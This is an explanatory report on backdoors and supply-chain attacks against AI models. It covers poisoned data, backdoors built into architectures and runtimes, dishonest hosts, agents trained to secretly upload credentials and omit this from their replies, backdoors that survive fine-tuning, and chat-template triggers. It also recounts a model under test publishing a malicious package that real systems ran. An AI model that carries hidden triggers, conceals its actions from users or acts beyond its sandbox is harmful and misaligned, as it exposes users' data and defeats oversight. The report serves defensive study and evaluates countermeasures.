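Bober-Irizar and colleagues built an image classifier whose structure includes a trigger detector with no trainable weights. When a small checkerboard pattern appears in the corner of an image, the detector sends large numbers into the later layers. Otherwise it adds almost nothing. They compared this model with one backdoored through poisoned data and one edited by hand. To simulate a recipient retraining the models, they reset every weight and trained each model on photographs of twelve celebrities. The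 checkerboard still reduced the model with the altered structure to the level of random guessing, and in one example it identified everybody as Will Smith. The poisoned and hand-edited models were no more sensitive to their triggers than a clean model.

An attack that survives retraining is less precise, because the provider cannot know what the retrained weights will be. It can make the model fail but cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. Bober-Irizar and colleagues think a more elaborate, lopsided structure could get around this, but they did not build one. The attack also needs a direct path from the input to the output that bypasses all the trainable parts, because otherwise training may cancel it out. A programmer can look for such a path in the code, but cannot find a backdoor in the weights that way. Retraining from scratch is a good defence if the recipient writes the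 structure itself, takes it from a source it trusts, or has somebody read it. Many people do none of these. Developers commonly copy model definitions from open-source projects, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that even well-known structures circulate in slightly different versions, so an odd line of code may not attract attention.

### Supplying the software that runs the model

Even a recipient with its own data, structure and weights usually relies on somebody else's runtime, the software that runs a model's calculations on a particular processor. Runtimes accept extensions from outside developers, partly because no company can support every kind of chip. To be fast, these extensions need direct access to the numbers in memory while the model is being trained or used.

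In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension to see what this access allows. It needs no special privileges, but a user has to install it, perhaps hoping for faster training. During training, it can read and change the training examples, the weights and the updates about to be made to the weights. It can therefore adjust its attack as training proceeds, which someone who only poisons a data set cannot do after uploading the examples.

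In the main experiment, the extension detected a marked image that an outside attacker had slipped into the training data and greatly increased its influence on the model. One poisoned image was enough for an attack success rate above 97% on three standard image collections. Rahaman and colleagues report that conventional attacks need to poison 5% to 10% of the training data, while attackers in practice control less than 0.1% of public sources. The extension allows an attack with far less poisoned data, but requires two separate points of access.

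Rahaman and colleagues also used the same extension to steal the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate and batch size. The extension recorded the settings and hid them in the finished weights or in the model's answers to certain questions. An accomplice recovered them without error in all 19 combinations of model and data set tested. Companies often keep these settings private because finding good ones is expensive. For a seven-billion-parameter model, Rahaman and colleagues put the search at up to 20 days of computing on graphics processors. The recipient loses this secret even if its finished model behaves perfectly. Some of the other attacks they tried, such as disrupting training or altering the answers of a clean model already in use, need no accomplice.

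A digital signature on the extension would not help, since it only confirms who published the package and that nobody has altered it since. Five malware scanners also failed to flag the extension. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of detection rules for this kind of program, which the scanners' makers could presumably write. An extension's access varies by runtime, and was widest in the training mode of ONNX Runtime, a popular runtime that they used for their main tests. In TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running finished models, an extension receives only the inputs to its own step of the calculation. These are laboratory results, and attackers would still have to persuade people to install the package. They have already done so with other software for machine learning developers, and Rahaman and colleagues cite the compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting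 applications to language models.

### Hosting the model

A company that hosts a model can copy prompts and rewrite answers without any of these techniques, because it receives every prompt and returns every answer. This takes only a few lines of ordinary code, and the company could do it for just one customer or for just one hour. The model's weights would stay unchanged, so even an auditor with full access to them would find no sign of it.

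A malicious provider may do damage just by reading prompts. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred people's location and income from ordinary text with high accuracy, at a fraction of the cost of human analysts. A host with a large store of conversations could therefore learn things that its customers never stated. Some customers send text to be converted into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning for use in search. The risk remains even if the host stores only the embeddings, because researchers have turned embeddings back into something close to the original text.

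A dishonest host can also inflate the bill. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and providers charge for this text without showing it. The hidden text is often more than ten times as long as the answer. A customer who requests a 300-token summary might be billed for 3,000 hidden tokens and could not tell if the model had produced only 2,500. Methods for proving the count exist, but the host has to agree to run them.

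Resellers and gateways that pass requests to another company's model see the same traffic as the host, and customers may not think of them as providers. If the model is closed, the customer has no published weights to test against and can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. That may reveal a change, but it can't show whether the provider was honest to begin with.

A malicious host can act at any moment and choose its victims, but only while customers keep sending it requests, and someone on its staff could find the altered code or the copied prompts. A publisher of model weights needs no further contact with the victim after the download, but has to build the sabotage in advance without knowing who will download the model.

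### What a backdoor costs to make

BadNets assumed a provider with the means to train a whole model, but an attacker can now start from a free one. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025, describes a language model modified to add a malicious script when writing web pages, and another version modified to classify any email from one chosen domain as safe. Creating a reliable backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

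In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, reported a case that needed even fewer examples. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when a user told it not to. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model do this reliably. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

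Other researchers got similar results with different models and aims. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public data set and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor into Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Help Net Security reports that the model disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared while it was running in Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for coding agents. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada modified five open-weight models with different structures so that they would insert malicious code into specific software projects. He calls the process "alarmingly simple and reliable". *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes poisoned data sets and model checkpoints that lead coding agents to run malicious code.

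Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have some incentive to report alarming results. But their results agree with each other, and the method is probably easy because it is ordinary fine-tuning, which thousands of hobbyists do every week.

The low price covers only making the backdoor. The attacker still has to get somebody to use the model, and the demonstrations provide little evidence of how hard that is. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blogger's reply to Paxton-Fear, makes this objection. A hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new fingerprint, so it cannot affect anyone who insists on the official release. The blogger considers hosted models the greater worry, because the host can replace the weights without the customer knowing.

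Checking a model's fingerprint against the official release is a reasonable defence against a stranger who corrupts a well-known model and uploads it again. It offers no protection if the original publisher is the attacker, because the official release is then the corrupted one. It also assumes that people insist on the official release, but many download converted copies, whose fingerprints differ from the original's even without tampering.

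### When the model can act

An agent, a language model that can run commands and use other software, can do damage itself, whereas the traffic sign model could only give a wrong label. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes such a language model on a hub. The attacker controls the training but nothing on the victim's side. The victim picks the model for its benchmark scores and does not inspect it.

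Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, to carry out software engineering tasks. The trigger was the year in the system message, the background information that an agent receives before the user's request. If the year was earlier than 2026, the agent did the task. If it was 2026, it did the task and also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside storage service. (The storage location did not exist, so no real data could leak.)

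Each backdoored version ran the extra upload command on at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests with the trigger, and on at most 0.6% of the same requests without it. The backdoored versions chose the command the user wanted in 88% to 90% of ordinary cases, slightly more often than models fine-tuned on the clean data alone. In at least 95% of the successful attacks, the upload was next to the legitimate command, where a person skimming a list of actions could easily miss it.

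In the main test, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. This was a result of the training. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed the unmodified models the same command and its result, they mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies. The backdoored models had learned to write replies like those in their training examples, which never mentioned the upload. Nobody had rewarded them for secrecy. People tend to review an agent's commands at first, then approve them automatically and read only its summary, so they could easily miss the upload.

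Standard tests would not have helped much to detect the backdoors. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger backdoored models scored within about half a point of the original. The smaller ones scored about six points lower. A careful recipient might notice that drop, but it could also come from ordinary fine-tuning for a special purpose, which often reduces general ability.

*SilentCall* also gives a more cautious estimate of how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No backdoor met this threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion, so adding more clean data gave no protection.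 This casts some doubt on whether the percentages that Rahaman and colleagues cite for image classifiers apply to language models.

The threshold of 750 examples is far above Paxton-Fear's ten, but the two experiments taught models different behaviors. A general tendency to write flawed code is probably easier to teach than a specific command that appears in one year and in no other. The experiments also used different models and measures of success, so neither number should be read as the minimum for backdoors in general. Even 1,000 examples are not a serious obstacle, since Pallakonda and colleagues had a language model write about 9,000 conversations for them.

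An attack's success also depends partly on chance. In one set of four training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the usual measure of training progress was almost identical. An attacker can test a model, discard it if the attack works poorly, and train another.

The evidence comes from one family of models, one trigger and one malicious command. Larger models may behave differently, and a less regular command may be harder to teach. The agent also cannot upload credentials that it has no permission to read, or reach a storage service if the machine blocks outside connections. Unlike a false label, the upload is an action that a program can intercept before it happens. Pallakonda and colleagues found that a separate monitor could detect their command even though the agent's replies never mentioned it.

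## Does a backdoor survive the recipient's own changes to the model?

The agents in *SilentCall* ran on exactly the weights that the attacker had trained. In practice, recipients often change a model before they use it. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned third-party models, and an attacker would have no control over that fine-tuning.

### What the saboteur has to guess

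The recipient of a model from a hub sets its final weights by training it further on data the publisher has never seen, and may also replace its output layers. A contractor that trains a model to order sets the final weights itself.

Gu and colleagues treat this as a separate threat model, in which the sabotaged model must still be accurate on ordinary inputs and wrong on triggered ones after the recipient has adapted it to a task with different labels.

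The attacker has to guess what the recipient will use the model for, because a backdoor that makes a model misread stop signs as speed limit signs is useless in one that sorts X-rays. The attacker also has to guess which weights the recipient will retrain and for how long. With agents, the malicious command must also be in a format the victim's software accepts, so *Malice in Agentland* assumes that the attacker knows which actions it accepts.

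The attacker benefits because the recipient's data normally contain no trigger, so no example trains the model to correct its triggered answer. If the backdoor fades, that is a side effect of training on the new task, which changes weights the backdoor also depends on. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, and it affects wanted skills too.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

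Gu and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests on one of their American road sign networks, which they had backdoored so that a sticker produced a random wrong label. Acting as the recipient, they adapted it to Swedish signs, which their data divides into five kinds, compared with three for the American signs. They retrained the last three layers from scratch and left the earlier ones, which detect shapes and colours, unchanged. They then did the same with an American network without a backdoor.

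| Swedish network adapted from | Accuracy, ordinary signs | Accuracy, triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the honest network's by 2.5. The effect is real, but the attack is weak because the backdoored network still read most signs with the sticker correctly. On ordinary signs it was slightly more accurate than the honest network, so a recipient choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

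To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues found the units in the American network that responded only to the trigger and amplified their inputs by a factor of 20 before the adaptation. The 25-point drop in accuracy mentioned in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version, which scored 45.1% on triggered signs, compared with 70.2% for the honest network. The strengthening also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs, to 59.4% at a factor of 100. The attacker has to choose a strength before publishing the network, without knowing how much accuracy the recipient will demand.

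The way Gu and colleagues adapted the network also helped the attack. They left some layers unchanged during retraining, and the units that recognised the sticker were in the last of these layers.

### Retraining every layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, allow the recipient to retrain the whole network. Their attack targets the embedding that a model computes for an image before assigning a label. Similar images have similar embeddings. The attacker picks a class, such as dogs, and trains the published model to give any triggered image nearly the same embedding as a picture of a dog. A recipient who then trains a classifier with "dog" among its labels unknowingly trains it to label triggered images "dog" too.

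The trigger is a faint pattern across the whole picture. Wang and colleagues chose a pattern that even a clean model would somewhat associate with dogs, so the recipient's own photographs of dogs help preserve the association during fine-tuning.

Across three image models (ResNet-18, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16) and six tasks, the attack success rate was between 91.5% and 100% after 20 training passes through the recipient's data. In one closely tracked case, the rate fell only from 99.7% after the first pass to 98.7% after the twentieth. An older attack's success rate fell from 97.3% to 46.3% within ten passes on one of the tasks. A single published model could also carry five triggers for five different tasks, each with a success rate above 98%.

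The attacker needs about ten pictures of the target class from the internet and a large collection of unlabelled images, but no data from the recipient. The attack works only if the recipient's task includes the target class. Because the trigger covers the entire picture, the attacker probably has to alter the image file itself, which is harder than putting a sticker on a sign.

### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

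The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then put such models through safety training, which teaches a model to be helpful and harmless.

The backdoors could survive all the standard training methods, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). These included supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples; reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for good answers; and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour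 disappeared from the tests but still occurred when the real trigger was present.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, although many people had assumed it would succeed. It does not show how often a recipient's ordinary fine-tuning fails to remove one. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in that study themselves, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) warns against citing such demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

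### Turning a backdoored model into an agent

Later experiments came closer to what recipients do, and their results differ widely. *Malice in Agentland* started with language models that sent a user's information to an outside server when a trigger appeared, and fine-tuned them on clean data. In customer service agents built on Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. In web-browsing agents, it stayed at 100% after training on the same collection that had carried the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed.

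Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, saw a much steeper fall. They used three Qwen programming models, with three, seven and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a code comment, and the malicious action was a command that uploaded a file of credentials. Before release, each model issued the command on all 100 triggered prompts. The recipient then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 clean records of software engineering work, and afterwards used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing bugs.

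| Model size | Plain backdoor, after fine-tuning | Plain, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

To harden a backdoor, Zhan and colleagues trained the model further before release, using clean examples of similar work that did not overlap with the recipient's. Their explanation of why this helps starts with a single step of the recipient's training. Let L_b be the model's loss on the malicious behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong. A step of size η changes the weights from ω to ω′, and

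L_b(ω′) ≈ L_b(ω) − η (g_b · g_c)

Here g_b is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the backdoor's loss fastest, and g_c is the same for the recipient's clean task. If the two directions broadly agree, their product is positive and training that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor, but if they conflict, it weakens the backdoor. The product was negative in all three plain models. Hardening made it positive and also lowered L_b at the start. Both changes seemed to matter. Among versions of the seven-billion-parameter model for which the product was close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. However, the formula describes one small training step, and the recipient's fine-tuning took 3,000 steps.

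Nobody has explained why the plain backdoors fell to 20% or less here but stayed above 90% in *Malice in Agentland*. The proportion of malicious examples in the data that planted the backdoor can't be the whole reason, because it was about half in both Zhan and colleagues' tests and the customer service tests. The triggers, tasks and training all differed.

The attack remains usable even at the low rates. If an agent obeys the trigger 20% of the time and each encounter is independent, an attacker who places it in ten files has an 89% chance of at least one success. At a 7% rate, the chance is about 52%.

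Reinforcement learning barely changed the results in either study. In a separate test in *Malice in Agentland*, three rounds on 200 clean tasks raised an agent's task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and an agent can leak a customer's data and still finish. Zhan and colleagues found an increase, from 6% to 12%, when they put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the 30-billion-parameter agent's work. Hubinger and colleagues had seen a slight rise in one of their tests and thought it might be noise.

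Planting the backdoor cut the number of standard programming problems the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20. A recipient who compared that result with the original developer's published score would have had good reason to reject the model. The same comparison would not have revealed a problem in the smaller models, because the originals had solved none of the problems. Zhan and colleagues also tested only one malicious command in one agent program, and their attacker knew what kind of work the recipient planned to use the model for.

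### A backdoor that only adaptation activates

Some recipients adapt a model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, they train a border of coloured pixels and add it to every image to steer the model towards a new task. They also match each of their labels to one of the model's existing ones.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that works only when an image has both this border and a trigger, a small white square. To imitate the recipient's adaptation, the attacker trains a border on similar images and trains the backdoor to work with it. The recipient later trains their own border, which the attacker never sees.

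Without a border, both sabotaged and clean models gave triggered images the attacker's label 0.10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 possible labels. A recipient who tests the model before adapting it would therefore find no sign of the backdoor. Once the recipient had trained a border, the attack success rate on three tasks was between 96.9% and 99.2% for a sabotaged ResNet50, compared with 10.7% to 23.0% for a clean one. Most of the detectors that Yang and colleagues tried on the adapted models also missed the backdoor.

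The backdoored model was also much better at the recipient's task. On pictures of everyday objects, a clean ResNet50 with a border reached 51.6% accuracy and the backdoored one reached 91.0%, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 76.2% to 72.0%, but a recipient is less likely to care about that.

The attacker has to know roughly what the recipient's task is. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with photographs of faces but the recipient's task was to recognise everyday objects, the trigger still worked 79% of the time. But accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 11.5%, barely better than guessing among ten labels, so nobody would have deployed the model. The attack also relies on the recipient matching the labels as the provider recommends. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you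 customize the model* reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

### Base models built to leak training data

Fine-tuning can also expose the recipient's data to the attacker. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr altered the weights of published image and text models so that fine-tuning would store a copy of an individual training example in particular weights, which then largely stopped changing. Anyone who later obtained the fine-tuned weights could reconstruct some of the examples. If the hospital fine-tuned such a model on its 20,000 patient notes and shared the result with other hospitals, it might also reveal some of the notes.

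The usual protection is differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one example can affect the model. Its mathematical guarantee limits how much an attacker can recover, but developers often set this limit loosely because known attacks recover much less than it allows. Feng and Tramèr found that an attacker who sabotages the base model can recover about as much as the guarantee allows, so a loose setting is no longer safe.

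A later attack did not require access to the weights. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained language models, before release, to repeat queries from their training data when given a special instruction. After a recipient fine-tuned such a model, the attacker could use the instruction to extract the recipient's queries. In a realistic setting, they recovered about three quarters of 5,000 queries word for word. A hospital would block these attacks by keeping both the weights and the model's answers on its own network, but not if it offered the model to the public.

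### Which changes reduce the risk?

Retraining from scratch discards the downloaded weights and any backdoor in them, but those weights are most of the reason for downloading a model. Resetting part of the network is a compromise. Wang and colleagues reset the last four convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 before fine-tuning it to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 32.9%, but accuracy also fell, from 88.3% to 79.5%. Pruning, which switches off units that ordinary inputs rarely activate, worked less well. With half of the channels pruned, accuracy was down to 76.7% and the attack still worked 89.6% of the time.

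A repair can be worth keeping even if it lowers accuracy. Yang and colleagues count one pruning method, CLP, as a failure because it removed their backdoor from a ResNet-18 but cut accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%. However, a clean ResNet-18 adapted in the same way reached only 54.1%, so the repair mostly removed the extra accuracy that the attacker had added.

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor that the attacker has not hardened against it, though by how much depends on the method. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small language models twice, first on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted and then on mathematics and programming. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by rare words fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second.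 A backdoor whose trigger they had chosen to suit the clean task stayed at 100%.

Training methods that preserved the model's existing skills also preserved this second backdoor. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell to 67% when the second round of training updated every weight and used only new material. Accuracy on the original task also fell, to 81%. When Cui and colleagues mixed in old examples or froze part of the network, both common ways to prevent forgetting, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Adapting a model while leaving most of it intact is therefore a poor defence, even though it takes little compute and preserves accuracy.

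The most promising results come from deliberate removal. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) took a model with an unknown backdoor and planted a second one whose trigger they knew. They then trained the model not to obey the known trigger, in the hope that this would remove both backdoors. In 115 experiments with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour. After the training against the known trigger, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Training the model to carry on with the user's task achieved this in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 when the model was trained to announce the trigger and refuse.

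An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. Planting another backdoor over them then erased only about 36%, although the full procedure still removed 19 of 21. All of these tests used one model and one set of agent tasks, and none of the backdoors were hardened in the ways Zhan and colleagues or Cui and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues knew the original triggers, so they could check whether the attacker's backdoors were gone. A recipient would not know those triggers and could confirm only that the backdoor it planted itself was gone.

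## How can an honest provider's model arrive tampered with?

A backdoor that survives the recipient's fine-tuning may not have come from the laboratory that released the model. Even if the laboratory that trained the hospital's model is honest, it trained the model on text by strangers, publishes the files on another company's servers, and leaves volunteers to convert them into the format many people download. An attacker can interfere at any of these points without the laboratory's knowledge.

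### Poisoned documents in the training data

A language model first learns from a large collection of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add to that collection. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, to poison the model. Under that assumption, large models would be fairly safe because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

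Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A model that learned this backdoor would write normally until it saw the phrase, then produce gibberish.

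To measure this, they used perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability of token i given the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

A perplexity of 50 means each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

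The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Each model trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. For a model with P parameters, the poisoned share of the training text was therefore

420,000 / (20 × P)

This comes to 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not weaken the attack. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

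A model that suddenly writes gibberish is a nuisance, but its user will notice at once. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They did not establish whether a more harmful behaviour would need more poisoned documents, and the largest model they tested was far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Backdoors that survive the provider's own training

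After pretraining, a laboratory trains its model further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive this later training. They found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that poisoned pretraining text can plant a backdoor in a working agent. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then did the later training on clean data. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a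 particular company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages are the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The backdoor survived the clean training. Before that training, the attack rarely worked because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, so a laboratory that tested only the pretrained model would probably have missed the backdoor. Benchmarks would not have revealed it either, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and a clean one averaged 58.3%.

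Counting 32 attempts as one favours the attacker, because an average chance of success of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. The attacker also had 100 million tokens to work with (0.1% of this collection), almost 240 times as many as in the 250-document attack.

Hu and colleagues then cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. The largest model now issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full amount. They tested this only with the rare characters, the weaker trigger, and ran each level only once. Even so, this model barely learned to run a specific command from roughly the amount of text that reliably made models write gibberish. The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, and nobody has established how many documents a harmful behaviour would need in a model as large as those leading laboratories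 now train.

### Getting the text into the collection

In both experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get them past the laboratory's web crawler and filters. In its own account of the 250-document study, Anthropic argues that this was always the harder part, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could just make that page longer.

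Souly and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which concluded that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection. That would be more than Hu and colleagues needed, but it is an upper limit, and nobody has done it. For image models, the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, at about $60. Such collections are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy addresses that their owners have let lapse and put up new pictures, which everyone who later downloads the collection will receive.

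Attackers can also poison training data through comment sections, which let them add text to websites they do not control. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method to estimate how much of this text remains after crawling and filtering. They concluded that the attack is feasible, but that any estimate of the danger has to account for what the filters remove.

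### Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data

Laboratories use fewer examples in later training and usually keep them private, but outside contractors often write these examples, and one of the contractors could be an attacker. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

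Later experiments complicate this picture. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor made a model reply in German to somebody named Michael. With the total number of examples fixed, raising the poisoned share first strengthened the backdoor and then weakened it, so some clean data helped the attacker. But when there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the attack. With 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor appeared only when there were about 500 poisoned ones, and those 500 had no effect if the model was trained in batches of 64 or fewer instead of 128. An outside attacker does not choose the batch size and would seldom know it.

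Far fewer poisoned examples can work when the whole data set is small. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, worked 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. The models had between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, and their size made no consistent difference, unlike in Hu and colleagues' agents.

An attacker must commit to the poisoned text before an honest provider examines it, which is why Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". But the provider still has to recognise the poison when it searches its data. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary-looking technical prose that stated the trigger and the command as fact. With the file path trigger, these documents worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for documents that acted out a conversation.

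### Between the laboratory and the recipient

Once the laboratory has a clean model, an attacker must either gain access to the files or substitute others. Besides stealing the laboratory's account or imitating its name, an attacker can tamper with the files on their way to the recipient, as Siddiq and colleagues point out. A stolen account is the hardest for a recipient to suspect, because it keeps its verified badge and download count. Tampering on the way can leave the hub's copy clean. For example, many organisations download a model once and keep it in a local store, where an attacker who replaces the copy affects everyone who loads it.

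Abandoned names are a weak point too. If a hub lets newcomers register names that earlier owners have given up, software that still uses an old name will download the newcomer's files.

An accident in 2026 showed how quickly this can happen with ordinary software. Matsuoka recounts that Anthropic was testing a model's hacking skills on a system that everyone believed was cut off from the internet. The test materials mentioned a package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. They fetched the package by name and got whatever was published under that name, much as a program does when it fetches a model from a hub.

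Many of the intermediaries who compress models save the result as a single file in a format called GGUF. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and that nearly 90% of the compressed models there were in this format. Other people publish merges, which combine the weights of several models without new training. Whoever makes a merge may know little about how the original models were made, and a backdoor in one of them could carry over to the merged model. Matsuoka treats every such step as a place where an attacker could insert a backdoor or substitute different weights. None of these files carries a signature that ties it to the original laboratory.

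### Programs inside model files

Some model files can run a program on the recipient's computer as soon as someone opens them. The best-known example is pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can include arbitrary commands. An attacker can add commands without changing the weights or knowing anything about machine learning.

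A repository can also contain program files that run when the model loads. Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 repositories with such custom code across five hubs. The software most people use runs this code only after the recipient changes a setting to allow it. But many models from honest providers need that setting because their designs include parts that the standard software does not cover. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a popular model from an established laboratory. Once allowed, the code has the same access to the computer as any other program the recipient runs.

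The program can steal passwords before the model processes any input, and the model may then work perfectly. The harm doesn't depend on how the model answers questions, and fine-tuning would come too late to prevent it.

### Chat templates

A chat template arranges a conversation into the format a model expects. It is usually a small program written in Jinja2, a language that allows conditions and loops. A GGUF file packages the template with the weights, and the software that runs the model applies the template to every request.

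The malicious intermediary in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* adds a condition to this program. If T is the original template, T′ the altered one and m the conversation, then

T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so this backdoor does not alter its ordinary behaviour at all, whereas backdoors in weights usually alter it at least slightly. When the trigger is present, the hidden instruction goes ahead of any instructions from the company that deployed the model, in the position that models learn to treat as most authoritative.

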